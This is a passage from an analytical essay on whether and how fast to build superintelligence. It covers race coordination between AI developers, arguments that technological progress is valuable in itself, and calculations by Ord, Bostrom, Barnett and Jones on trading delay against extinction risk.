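A government that thinks its survival is at stake won't accept another's promise to hold back without checking. Katzke and Futerman argue that the checks needn't be perfect. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back as long as there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. That threshold would be higher if being left behind were worse. Katzke and Futerman also explain that arms control treaties are still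 rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal other military secrets. They hope that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary uses of AI, so that inspectors could look for it without seeing much else.

A developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do is also a test of sincerity, but an easy one to fake. If the developer expects its rivals never to agree, it can make the promise without expecting to have to slow down. A man who says he would give up smoking if his wife did may mean it, but he probably doesn't if he keeps buying her cigarettes. Working to get rivals to agree is better evidence of a developer's sincerity. It can do this by saying exactly what it would accept, letting inspectors in before it has to, and supporting laws that would bind everyone.

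The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, was preliminary to any such promise, because nobody who signed it committed to slowing down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, still thought it useful, writing that it helps to create "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. People have common knowledge of something when they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt because a hunter who wants to stay at his post may still leave if he thinks the others doubt him.

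The signatories include Amodei and the heads of research at OpenAI and Meta, so rivals can no longer easily say they are alone in their worries. But the comments published with the statement are personal, and a chief scientist who wants to slow down can't commit the company to doing so. Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

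By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both gone further. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would agree on these limits and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The two men also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If they mean it, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they prefer holding back to winning a dangerous race.

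Anthropic's proposal relies more on law. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer observe his proposed waiting period for much stronger models, and to let the government block risky training. His answer to the objection about China, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei has often warned about authoritarian AI, so his answer makes it harder for other American companies to say they have no time for precautions.

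Anthropic's six-week delay did not depend on anyone else's agreement. The delay may be worth only a few days, but someone has to move first. A developer that gives up even a little without a guarantee offers its rivals better evidence than another promise would.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on how to measure whether a developer is keeping to a limit, because Anthropic has doubts about perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested. A promise to slow down if the other company does means very little until each can tell whether the other has slowed.

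Outsiders have another reason to be wary of these offers. Critics of pacing warn that government limits could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also welcome having fewer competitors, so its support for a slowdown is most convincing when the rules would reduce its lead.

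## Whether progress can be its own goal

Two developers who agree to slow down may both still assume that they are working toward a worthwhile goal. People usually call movement toward such a goal progress, and some value progress so highly that they see no need to explain what it is for.

In *What is progress?*, Jason Crawford, founder of an American institute called the Roots of Progress, writes that progress in its most basic sense means moving to a state that is further along by some standard, so it can be good, neutral or bad. He uses disease as an example. Doctors say that a cancer has progressed when it has spread.

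People more often use the word for change that makes things better, and "better" needs a standard too. A missile that flies too fast for anyone to shoot down is an improvement for the army that owns it, but not for the people who live within its range. Let $V$ be a standard that ranks states of the world. A change from an earlier state $a$ to a later state $b$ is progress by that standard if

$$V(b) > V(a).$$

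Without $V$, all anyone can say is that $b$ is different from $a$.

We can judge progress without picturing a perfect world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* explains that the philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks of progress as "progress from" a problem rather than "progress to" a fixed goal. A plumber who mends a leak has made progress without knowing what the ideal house would look like, but the repair counts as progress only if somebody minds the leak.

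### How invention came to stand for improvement

Plato and Aristotle thought that human affairs went in cycles, with disaster always returning. In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the world more than any empire had, and he hoped that science would go on improving human life. The 18th-century French thinkers Turgot and Condorcet turned this hope into a theory of history. They believed that scientific discovery and political freedom would strengthen each other and make people better off in the long run, though neither carefully defined "better off". Condorcet wrote his account while hiding from arrest during the Terror, shortly before he died in a cell, yet he thought that nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue by "a chain which cannot be broken".

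If more knowledge brought more happiness and virtue, nobody would need to measure those separately. Inventions are also much easier to count. By the middle of the 19th century, many Americans saw the railway as the clearest sign that their whole society was advancing. *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Daniel Webster, a US senator, praised the railway because rich and poor could both ride on it, but complained that its builders levelled fine fields and filled in beautiful valleys.

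Crawford thinks people in the 19th century were wrong to believe that progress was inevitable and that moral progress would always keep up with material progress. The world wars and totalitarian governments of the 20th century refuted both beliefs, but people still often call a country with faster computers "more advanced" without adding "in computing".

### Valuing change or capability

Someone who wants progress for its own sake might value change itself, greater capability, or striving. Or they might trust progress to bring other good things.

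Hardly anyone values change as such. Someone who cared only about change would be as pleased when a town closed a hospital as when it opened one. People do enjoy novelty, and Marc Andreessen, an American investor whose firm backs AI companies, writes that he believes in "increasing interestingness". But interestingness is already a standard for judging change, and a doubtful one, since a plague is more interesting than ordinary life.

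Capability is a more plausible thing to value. Crawford defines progress in capabilities as growth in our ability to do whatever we decide to do, and distinguishes it from progress in outcomes, which is movement towards what is actually good. Capabilities can grow without outcomes improving. Just before the First World War, German chemists learned to make ammonia on an industrial scale from nitrogen in the air, using the Haber-Bosch process. Farmers use the ammonia as fertiliser, and billions of people now depend on it for food. During the war, Germany used the same capability to make explosives.

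A defender can reply that capability, like money, is worth having whatever one wants to use it for. Andreessen (2023) argues along these lines in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, saying that he focuses on material things because abundance "opens the space for religion, for politics, and for choices of how to live". A woman who no longer has to carry water for three hours a day can spend the time studying, praying or talking to her friends, and nobody has to decide for her which is best.

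Freedom is a good reason to want capability, but it makes capability a means. Whether capability brings freedom also depends on who gains it. If my neighbour buys a rifle, he can do more than before, but I may have to stay out of my garden. If we both buy rifles, we each have more options and less safety, much like rivals in an arms race. So even someone who values freedom above all else can't assume that more powerful technology means more of it. They have to look at which choices the technology opens and closes, and for whom.

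### The appeal to physics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, does seem to treat the growth of capability as an end. The movement began on Twitter in 2022 and wants technology, especially AI, to advance faster. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* calls it an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* identifies one of its founders, who posts as Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing and AI at Google.

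In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from the physics of heat that the universe favours arrangements of matter that are better at capturing useful energy and using it up. On their account, life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a growing civilisation does it better still. They therefore want to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they would be content for machines to carry intelligence forward.

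The physics they rely on includes a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much entropy (roughly, disorder) a process produces. When an egg falls and breaks, $\sigma$ is enormous, which is why nobody ever sees a broken egg put itself back together. But the formula compares a process with the same process run backwards. It doesn't compare one future with another, so it doesn't show that a galaxy full of computers is more likely than one full of bare rock. Jeremy England, a physicist whom the notes cite, has proposed that matter with an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself so as to absorb and use up more of that energy. That is an interesting hypothesis about some physical systems, but it is a long way from a law of civilisation.

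Even if the universe did favour energy-hungry civilisations, that would be a prediction, not a reason to help. A reader made this objection in a comment below the notes, imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The argument would also favour the tumour, because tumours are very good at capturing energy and copying themselves.

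Jezos and bayeslord could answer that they want energy turned into something useful, not merely used up, and they do write of converting it to "utility". But then they need to say what is useful and to whom, and they can't derive that from physics. If they mean useful to people, they should care a great deal whether people survive the change to machines.

Their practical argument is better. They think the economy is too complicated for regulators' simple models, and a regulator's mistake affects everyone, whereas people in a market try many things at once and keep what works. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members differ more. But natural selection improves a population by letting the less fit members die out. This works for restaurants, because a city has thousands of them and can lose a few hundred every year,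 but not for an experiment that involves all of humanity, because nobody outside the experiment could learn from its failure.

### The pleasure of building

The German philosopher Robert Spaemann distinguished two kinds of progress with the examples of building a house and learning a Beethoven sonata. Putting up the walls is progress only if there will eventually be a house. A pianist, though, can make progress for years without mastering the sonata, because playing the piano is worth doing anyway.

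The New Atlantis essay uses Spaemann's distinction to conclude that Andreessen is more like the pianist than he seems. He writes constantly about solving problems, as a house builder might, but he doesn't seem to care much which problems they are or what the solutions are for. He believes in adventure, greatness, and "the satisfaction of building something new". He also writes that people should deliberately make themselves "the kind of people who can advance technology", which the essay compares to a cat chasing its tail.

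Striving is one of the good things in life, and someone who loves designing engines needs no other reason to spend a Sunday doing it. Like knowledge, striving may well be valuable for its own sake. But we can still judge it by its results and aims. A pianist who gets steadily worse isn't making progress, however hard she practises, and a forger may strive as hard as an honest painter.

The value of striving also does little to justify building AI in particular, let alone building it quickly. People can strive at medicine, carpentry or making AI safe instead. Valuing the effort gives someone no reason to want a machine that does the work for them. Andreessen seems to recognize this when he writes, against paying everyone a basic income, that "man was meant to be useful".

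The essay also tells of Bernard Moitessier, a French sailor who in 1968 joined a race to sail alone around the world without stopping. He had rounded the three great capes and had a good chance of winning when he decided he didn't want to go back to Plymouth and collect the prize. He kept sailing, halfway round the world again, to Tahiti. Moitessier plainly valued sailing for itself, since he gave up the prize for more of it, and because he was alone on board, he could do so without endangering a crew.

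### Progress as a sign of other goods

Most defenders of progress don't claim that it is an end in itself when they explain their view. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford says that science, technology and industry are good "not in themselves" but because they promote human well-being. He belongs to progress studies, a loose community of writers and researchers who want to understand why living standards have risen so much in the last two centuries and how to keep them rising. Crawford explains that when its members praise progress without saying what kind, they are assuming that greater capabilities lead, on the whole, to better lives.

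The claim that growth leads to good things is about consequences, so it could be false, and its defenders need evidence for it. Andreessen obscures this by writing both that growth *is* progress and that everything good is "downstream of growth". Only the second statement can be tested, because if growth is progress by definition, no amount of misery could count against it.

Two centuries ago roughly four in ten children died before they were five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Marian Tupy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives more recent figures in *The World Is Indeed Improving* (Cato Unbound, 2021). Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 52.6 years in 1960 to 72.4 in 2017. Average income in China, adjusted for inflation, rose from $238 in 1952 to $19,800 in 2019. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, incomes rose by 74 percent over recent decades.

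Technology, including vaccines, clean water, fertiliser and electric light, explains much of this. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors and their companies keep only about 2 percent of the value that new technology creates. The rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. This is a good answer to the claim that technology enriches only its owners. But the estimate covers how people share the gains from higher productivity, and it doesn't subtract harm to people who never bought the product.

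Past improvements in health and safety didn't come from technology alone. A city that wanted sewers needed engineers and a council willing to tax people for them. Governments made factories safer and paid for vaccination. The historical record shows the results of invention combined with a good deal of regulation and public spending, so we can't tell from it what invention would have done without them.

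### From past gains to this technology

The main worry about superintelligence is a disaster that could happen only once, so even if technology has usually made people better off, it does not follow that AI will too.

A rough calculation shows how little the record can rule out. Imagine that historians draw up a list of 100 major technologies, none of which ended civilisation. If each had carried a 3 percent chance of doing so, the chance of surviving them all would have been

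$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048.$$

The average risk was therefore probably below 3 percent. But if each technology had carried a 1 percent risk, the chance of survival would have been about 37 percent, so our survival would not be very surprising. The record is also weaker evidence of safety than this calculation suggests, because a technology that killed everyone would have left no historians to list it.

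Also, the list is evidence about AI only if AI is like the other things on it. Many of the people building AI think it isn't, since they put the danger at 10 percent or more. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier mentions that some AI safety researchers ask whether their own principles would have told people to delay the printing press. That is a good question for anyone who wants to slow technology down in general. But as far as anybody knows, the people who built the press didn't think it had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

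Crawford himself doesn't infer that AI must be good because earlier technology was. He agrees with Collier that there is "not a single dial of progress" that people can only turn up or down. They can try to develop protective technologies first, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air or checks that stop laboratories from making dangerous DNA to order. He wants companies to test AI models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. He opposes requiring a government agency to approve each model, or licensing chips and training runs, because he fears these measures would halt progress or require too much surveillance. He also finds that people who call for steering technology seldom say which technologies they would steer, and soon ask for a pause instead.

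Crawford and Collier disagree more about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Crawford says that people in the progress movement tend to refuse to estimate them because too much is unknown. Collier thinks this goes too far, since many of the arguments concern systems that exist now and what they might do within a few decades. If AI is too unlike earlier technologies for anyone to estimate its danger, the history of steam engines and penicillin can't be used to estimate its benefits either.

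Crawford himself says the lesson of the 20th century is that progress isn't automatically good and that people have to steer it. Someone who accepts this can be as enthusiastic about technology as Andreessen and still think a particular project should wait.

### Counting the hidden costs

Critics of optimistic accounts of progress often say that defenders of these accounts use evidence selectively. Dirk Philipsen, who debated Tupy, complains in Cato Unbound's *Rethinking Values and Well-Being* (2021) that people shut down discussions of progress by bringing up life expectancy in the Middle Ages. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on threats to civilisation, makes the case at much greater length in *Development in Progress* (2024). It calls our present idea of progress immature because we count a technology's intended benefits and leave out its side effects. It argues that a change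 should count as progress only if people have identified those side effects and dealt with them as far as they reasonably can.

Its first example is leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Cars ran better, but for decades their exhausts spread lead, which damages children's brains. The last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019, though that figure covers lead from every source, including paint and old batteries.

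Leaded petrol is an example of progress by a narrow standard. It made engines run more smoothly but did great harm to children's health. The harm was foreseeable, because workers who made the additive were already dying of lead poisoning in the 1920s.

The project's argument is weaker for its main example, the Haber-Bosch process. The project lists about thirty harms, among them polluted drinking water, dead zones in the sea, greenhouse gases, lost varieties of crops and the growth of factory farming. Many of these are serious. But it also concedes that the process largely freed people from famine, and that almost two-fifths of the people now alive wouldn't exist without it. Counting the harms doesn't show whether they outweigh these benefits. That requires estimating how large each harm is, and how much of it people could have avoided while still making fertiliser. Some items on the list,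 such as city life and genetically modified crops, have so many other causes that it is hard to attribute them to the process.

The project has the same trouble with poverty. It points out that about as many people live in extreme poverty now as in 1800. But there were about a billion people in 1800 and there are more than eight billion now. If the number of very poor people has stayed near 800 million, their share of humanity has fallen from about

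$$\frac{0.8}{1} = 80\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.8}{8} = 10\%.$$

Both facts matter. Other people's comfort does not relieve the misery of 800 million people, but a child born today is far less likely to be one of them.

The project has a stronger case when it says that the usual poverty line is too low. The economist Lant Pritchett agrees, and in *Why “poverty” at low-bar poverty lines can no longer be the goal* he calls the old line of a dollar a day "unreasonably penurious". He also notes that nearly all developing countries now have very few people below it. Having so few people below the line is a reason to raise it, and is also an improvement.

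The project says that much of the increase in life expectancy comes from fewer deaths in infancy, and that many old people spend their extra years ill and lonely. The point about old age is important, because a long life can be a bad one. The point about infancy corrects a common mistake about how long adults used to live, but it hardly makes the gain less valuable, especially to parents.

So the examples support part of the project's conclusion, that people should subtract the costs before they call something progress, including costs to those who had no say, such as children, people not yet born and animals. Factory farming alone makes it hard to claim that the last century was progress for chickens. But the examples don't show that harm usually outweighs benefit, because the project lists technologies that went wrong without counting those that went right, the same kind of one-sided selection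 it accuses the optimists of.

The project's demand that people deal with side effects in advance also needs care. In 1913 nobody could have foreseen most of what cheap fertiliser would lead to, and a rule strict enough to stop it would have left many people hungry. The project qualifies its demand with the word "reasonably", but this leaves largely open how much caution is enough. That must depend on how bad the surprises could be and how quickly people could undo them.

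The project's argument matters most for AI on this point, even for readers who think it too gloomy about the past. Leaded petrol took decades to spread around the world and a hundred years to eliminate. New software can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day it comes out. If technology becomes more powerful and spreads faster, while people take as long as ever to notice harm and agree on what to do, the same rate of mistakes will do more damage.

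### What capability scores measure

AI developers have many ways to measure how far their systems have advanced. They test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and report the percentage it gets right. Forecasters look at how long a coding task can be before the model fails at it. OpenAI has suggested perplexity as the measure for its proposed limits on AI.

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by a piece of text. The model reads the text one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to everything that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the $i$-th word that actually came, and there are $N$ words, then

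$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

This formula doesn't depend on what the text is about or how anyone will use the model. A model with a lower score may have a better grasp of medical notes or of how swindlers write to pensioners. An AI company's sales staff could present a fall in perplexity as good news, but under OpenAI's proposal the same fall could cause the company to reach a limit. So people can see the same number as an achievement or a warning, depending on what they think the model will be used for and whether they trust its makers to control it.

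Capability scores are still useful. Anyone who wants to limit a dangerous capability must be able to detect it, just as a driver needs a speedometer to keep to a speed limit. But scores can't determine which goals are worth pursuing, though companies and journalists often treat a record score as if it did. Scores are easy to produce and compare, whereas it may take years to find out whether a technology has made people healthier or less lonely.

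Suppose a hospital buys a new model that scores 95 percent on a test of diagnosis, where the old one scored 80. Patients will benefit only if doctors consult it, if they can tell when it is wrong, and if the hospital can treat the conditions it finds. If the main problem is a shortage of nurses, the death rate may not change. To find out whether the model helped, the hospital would have to track how many of its patients recovered.

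## What is gained by reaching the benefits sooner

A hospital that waits a year for a better model may lose patients the model would have saved. Some writers apply the same reasoning to the whole world. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each day of delay would lead to more deaths than almost any earthquake has caused.

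Reaching the benefits sooner is the best argument for building AI quickly. It applies even if no one values progress for its own sake and even if the developer has no rivals.

### The case from people alive now

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, judges AI by what it would do for people alive today, mainly through faster medical progress and greater prosperity. He does so because he thinks people can't predict the effects of their choices over millions of years. Experts on housing disagree about what a policy will do in twenty years, and nobody would accept a terrible war because of a calculation about the next billion years. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate work, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

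Barnett would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. But he would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

A rough sum shows where the line between his two examples falls. Suppose AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and count all deaths equally. At 170,000 a day, a year's delay costs about 62 million lives (and ten years' delay about 620 million, rather fewer than Barnett's figure). As a share of everyone alive, that is

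$$\frac{62 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.8\%.$$

A one-year delay prevents more deaths among people alive today than it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, rather than all of them, the threshold is 0.4 points. A ten-point reduction from a one-year delay is far above the threshold, and a reduction of a tenth of a point per year is far below it. Most people could agree with Barnett about both cases and still disagree about any delay that a government might actually propose.

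In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that everyone alive will die anyway unless somebody builds AGI. He writes that extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He thinks people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He leaves out the people who would be born in a world without AGI, because the slightest change in when a child is conceived produces a different person, so there is no definite group to ask.

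When medicine saves a life, it only postpones a death that would have happened anyway. If postponing deaths is valuable enough to justify a great risk, then causing eight billion people to die early must be very bad. Decker also says that death does not matter at all to the dead, which weakens his own case because it makes immortality seem less worth the risk.

People also care about what happens after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Most people would be appalled, although their own lives would be no shorter and, on Decker's account, they would have no reason to mind. A teacher or a cancer researcher might find it hard to go on working.

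### Moving all of history forward by a year

Economists often give a broader argument for speed. If life generally gets better, bringing all progress forward by a year makes nearly every later year better than it would have been. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that this argument ignores how humanity's history ends.

Let $v(t)$ be how good life is for humanity at time $t$, from now ($t=0$) until humanity ends at time $T$. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the whole future as the area under this curve:

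$$V = \int_0^T v(t)\,dt.$$

Now move all progress forward by a short time $d$, so that people at time $t$ live as they would otherwise have lived at $t+d$. If the end date stays where it was, perhaps because an asteroid is already on its way, the new total is

$$\int_0^T v(t+d)\,dt = V - \int_0^d v(t)\,dt + \int_T^{T+d} v(t)\,dt \approx V + d\,[v(T) - v(0)].$$

People skip a period as good as the present and gain an extra one at the end, when life is much better. But the end might also come sooner by $d$. Ord's example is a technology that leads to extinction shortly after someone discovers it. The new total is then

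$$\int_0^{T-d} v(t+d)\,dt = V - \int_0^d v(t)\,dt \approx V - d\,v(0).$$

People skip the same period and nothing replaces it. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Suppose the value of a year rises evenly from 1 to 100 over a century, after which humanity ends. The total is $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$. If the end date is fixed, a one-year advance adds $100 - 1 = 99$, or about 2 percent. If the end also comes a year sooner, the total falls by 1.

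That looks like a good bet, and Ord sees why it might be. If $q$ is the chance that the end date is fixed, an advance is worthwhile on average when

$$q\,[v(T)-v(0)] > (1-q)\,v(0), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{v(0)}{v(T)}.$$

If the last years are ten times as good as the present, a 10 percent chance is enough. In the example, the chance only has to exceed 1 percent. Ord calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

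However, it assumes that haste only moves the danger to an earlier date. Haste may also increase the danger, by leaving less time for safety work. Suppose a one-year advance adds a probability $p$ of losing everything at the start. Even with a fixed end date, the gain disappears when

$$(1-p)(5{,}050 + 99) = 5{,}050, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.019.$$

An added risk of about 1.9 percentage points cancels the benefit of getting everything a year early. The longer the good years last, the less risk it is worth taking to gain a year. If life stayed at 100 for another million years, getting everything a year early would still gain only 99 out of a total of about 100 million, so an added risk of one in a million would cancel the gain.

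Ord thinks economists missed the problem because their models usually run for ever, so there is always another good year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's returns come from the next investor's money. Other models give less weight to later years simply because they are later, so a case for speed can succeed by neglecting the people who live near the end.

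One reply is that progress can protect humanity from natural disasters such as asteroids, but Ord cites evidence from the fossil record that natural extinction risk is below one in a thousand per century, and he thinks the dangers people create are larger. Another reply is that factory farming makes the present worse than nothing. If so, $v(0)$ is negative, and skipping a year is a gain even if the end comes sooner. This argument would be odd coming from most enthusiasts, who think the present is the best time there has ever been.

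Ord argues that defenders of progress need to know what is likely to end humanity, which they can't learn from a long record of rising living standards. They could also favour some kinds of progress over others, such as better institutions before more dangerous weapons. Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad or that stopping it would be better.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion on a far larger scale in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He estimated that the galaxies near our own could one day support more than $10^{23}$ human lives, so every second of delay in settling them wastes a vast number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay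 of more than ten million years.

The figure is easier to believe because one percent of a billion years is ten million years. Anyone who counts all possible future people equally, and expects people to exist for a billion years, will get a similar figure.

Barnett's main objection is that the argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would remain and might settle the galaxies themselves. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, and says it would be a disaster for eight billion people but not one on an astronomical scale.

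Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth could achieve, such as machines that fill the galaxies with something worthless. So the disagreement is about whether the machines' civilisation would be worth having. Bostrom has imagined a future of great wealth with nobody conscious to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks it is a mistake to assume that only biological brains can give rise to moral value. He may be right, but a conscious machine could still live a miserable life or care about nothing that matters. It would be reckless to count on such machines having good lives when nobody knows how to check.

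Barnett also says that defenders of delay must show that it would put the world on a permanently better course. That is hard to show for most policies, but preventing extinction would qualify because extinction is permanent. His stronger point is that a delay might only postpone the same extinction, in which case humanity would gain only a few more years.

Waiting is also risky for those who care most about the far future, since something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this risk against the risk of launching AI. In the model, waiting makes sense as long as the chance of a safe launch grows, in percentage terms, faster than other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until the launch. If another year of work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 95 to 96 percent, and other disasters carry a risk of 0.1 percent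 a year, it is better to wait. The gains from further work eventually shrink, and Binder was surprised at how easily it could become rational to launch with a remaining risk of a few percent. He found it worrying that it would be rational for selfish people to accept even more risk.

### The patient and the operation

Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people who already exist. In a 2026 paper, he works out how much more. Critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

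He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x < 97.1\%.$$

If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

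Hardly anyone would accept a 97 percent chance of dying this afternoon for a 3 percent chance of living to 1,400. Bostrom himself makes a similar point, that few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer, as a patient can often wait for a better surgeon.

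So he adds safety research that lowers the risk by a steady percentage each year. Everybody should then wait until a further year of research would save fewer people than die during it. Rearranging his formula gives the level of risk at which this happens:

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before AI (1/40), $m_1$ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and $r$ is how fast research reduces the risk. If the risk starts below $p^*$, launch is immediate in the model.

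| Research lowers the risk each year by | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the launch levels follow from the formula. Waits are longest when research moves at a moderate speed, because very slow research gives little reason to wait and very fast research is soon finished.

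The model overstates the case for launching early because it makes the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent of people a year. The current rate is about 0.8 percent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because much of the world's population is young. Using 0.8 percent instead lowers the launch level in the middle row from 19 percent to about 6 percent. This correction works best for short delays, which are the ones under discussion, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

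The best time to launch also depends on other assumptions. If people care 3 percent less about each later year, and safety research cuts a starting risk of 50 percent by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years, whereas in the original model it was to launch at once. The waits are shorter if life after AI would be much better. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people could wait far longer, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. Bostrom considers a 90 percent fall in age-related decline within five years, and estimates that fifty years of safety research would then involve no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now.

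This suggests building medical AI first and superintelligence later, but Barnett doubts that would work. In a comment under his essay, he predicts that specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will do much less for health than general-purpose agents that can do many people's jobs. He says more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed an industry that could make liquid helium. But this also means that much of the work of curing diseases doesn't have to wait for superintelligence. If companies build the factories and doctors prepare the trials in the meantime, delaying the AI by a year may delay the cures by less than a year.

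The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should also favour speed. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says that he is 58, older than most of the people in Bostrom's calculation, and finds the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. People can care more about their grandchildren's survival than about benefiting from AI themselves.

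Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his analysis. In an opening note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that working out the best date all things considered would mean including factors he set aside.

### What extra wealth is worth

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up these risk figures.

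Americans act as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. Society should run the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is $10/1 = 10$.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so there is a limit to how much well-being wealth can add. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent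 and a total risk of 4 percent. If the AI's risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the target multiple is 5. People are already past that, so they should never switch the AI on, for either value of $\gamma$.

In Jones's other model, the risk of extinction is taken once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

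| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble. A billionaire who can already buy anything he wants would be foolish to risk his life for another billion. Longer life justifies a much larger gamble, because people would be risking their lives to gain more life. So a developer who promises cheaper goods has a much weaker case for haste than one who can cure diseases.

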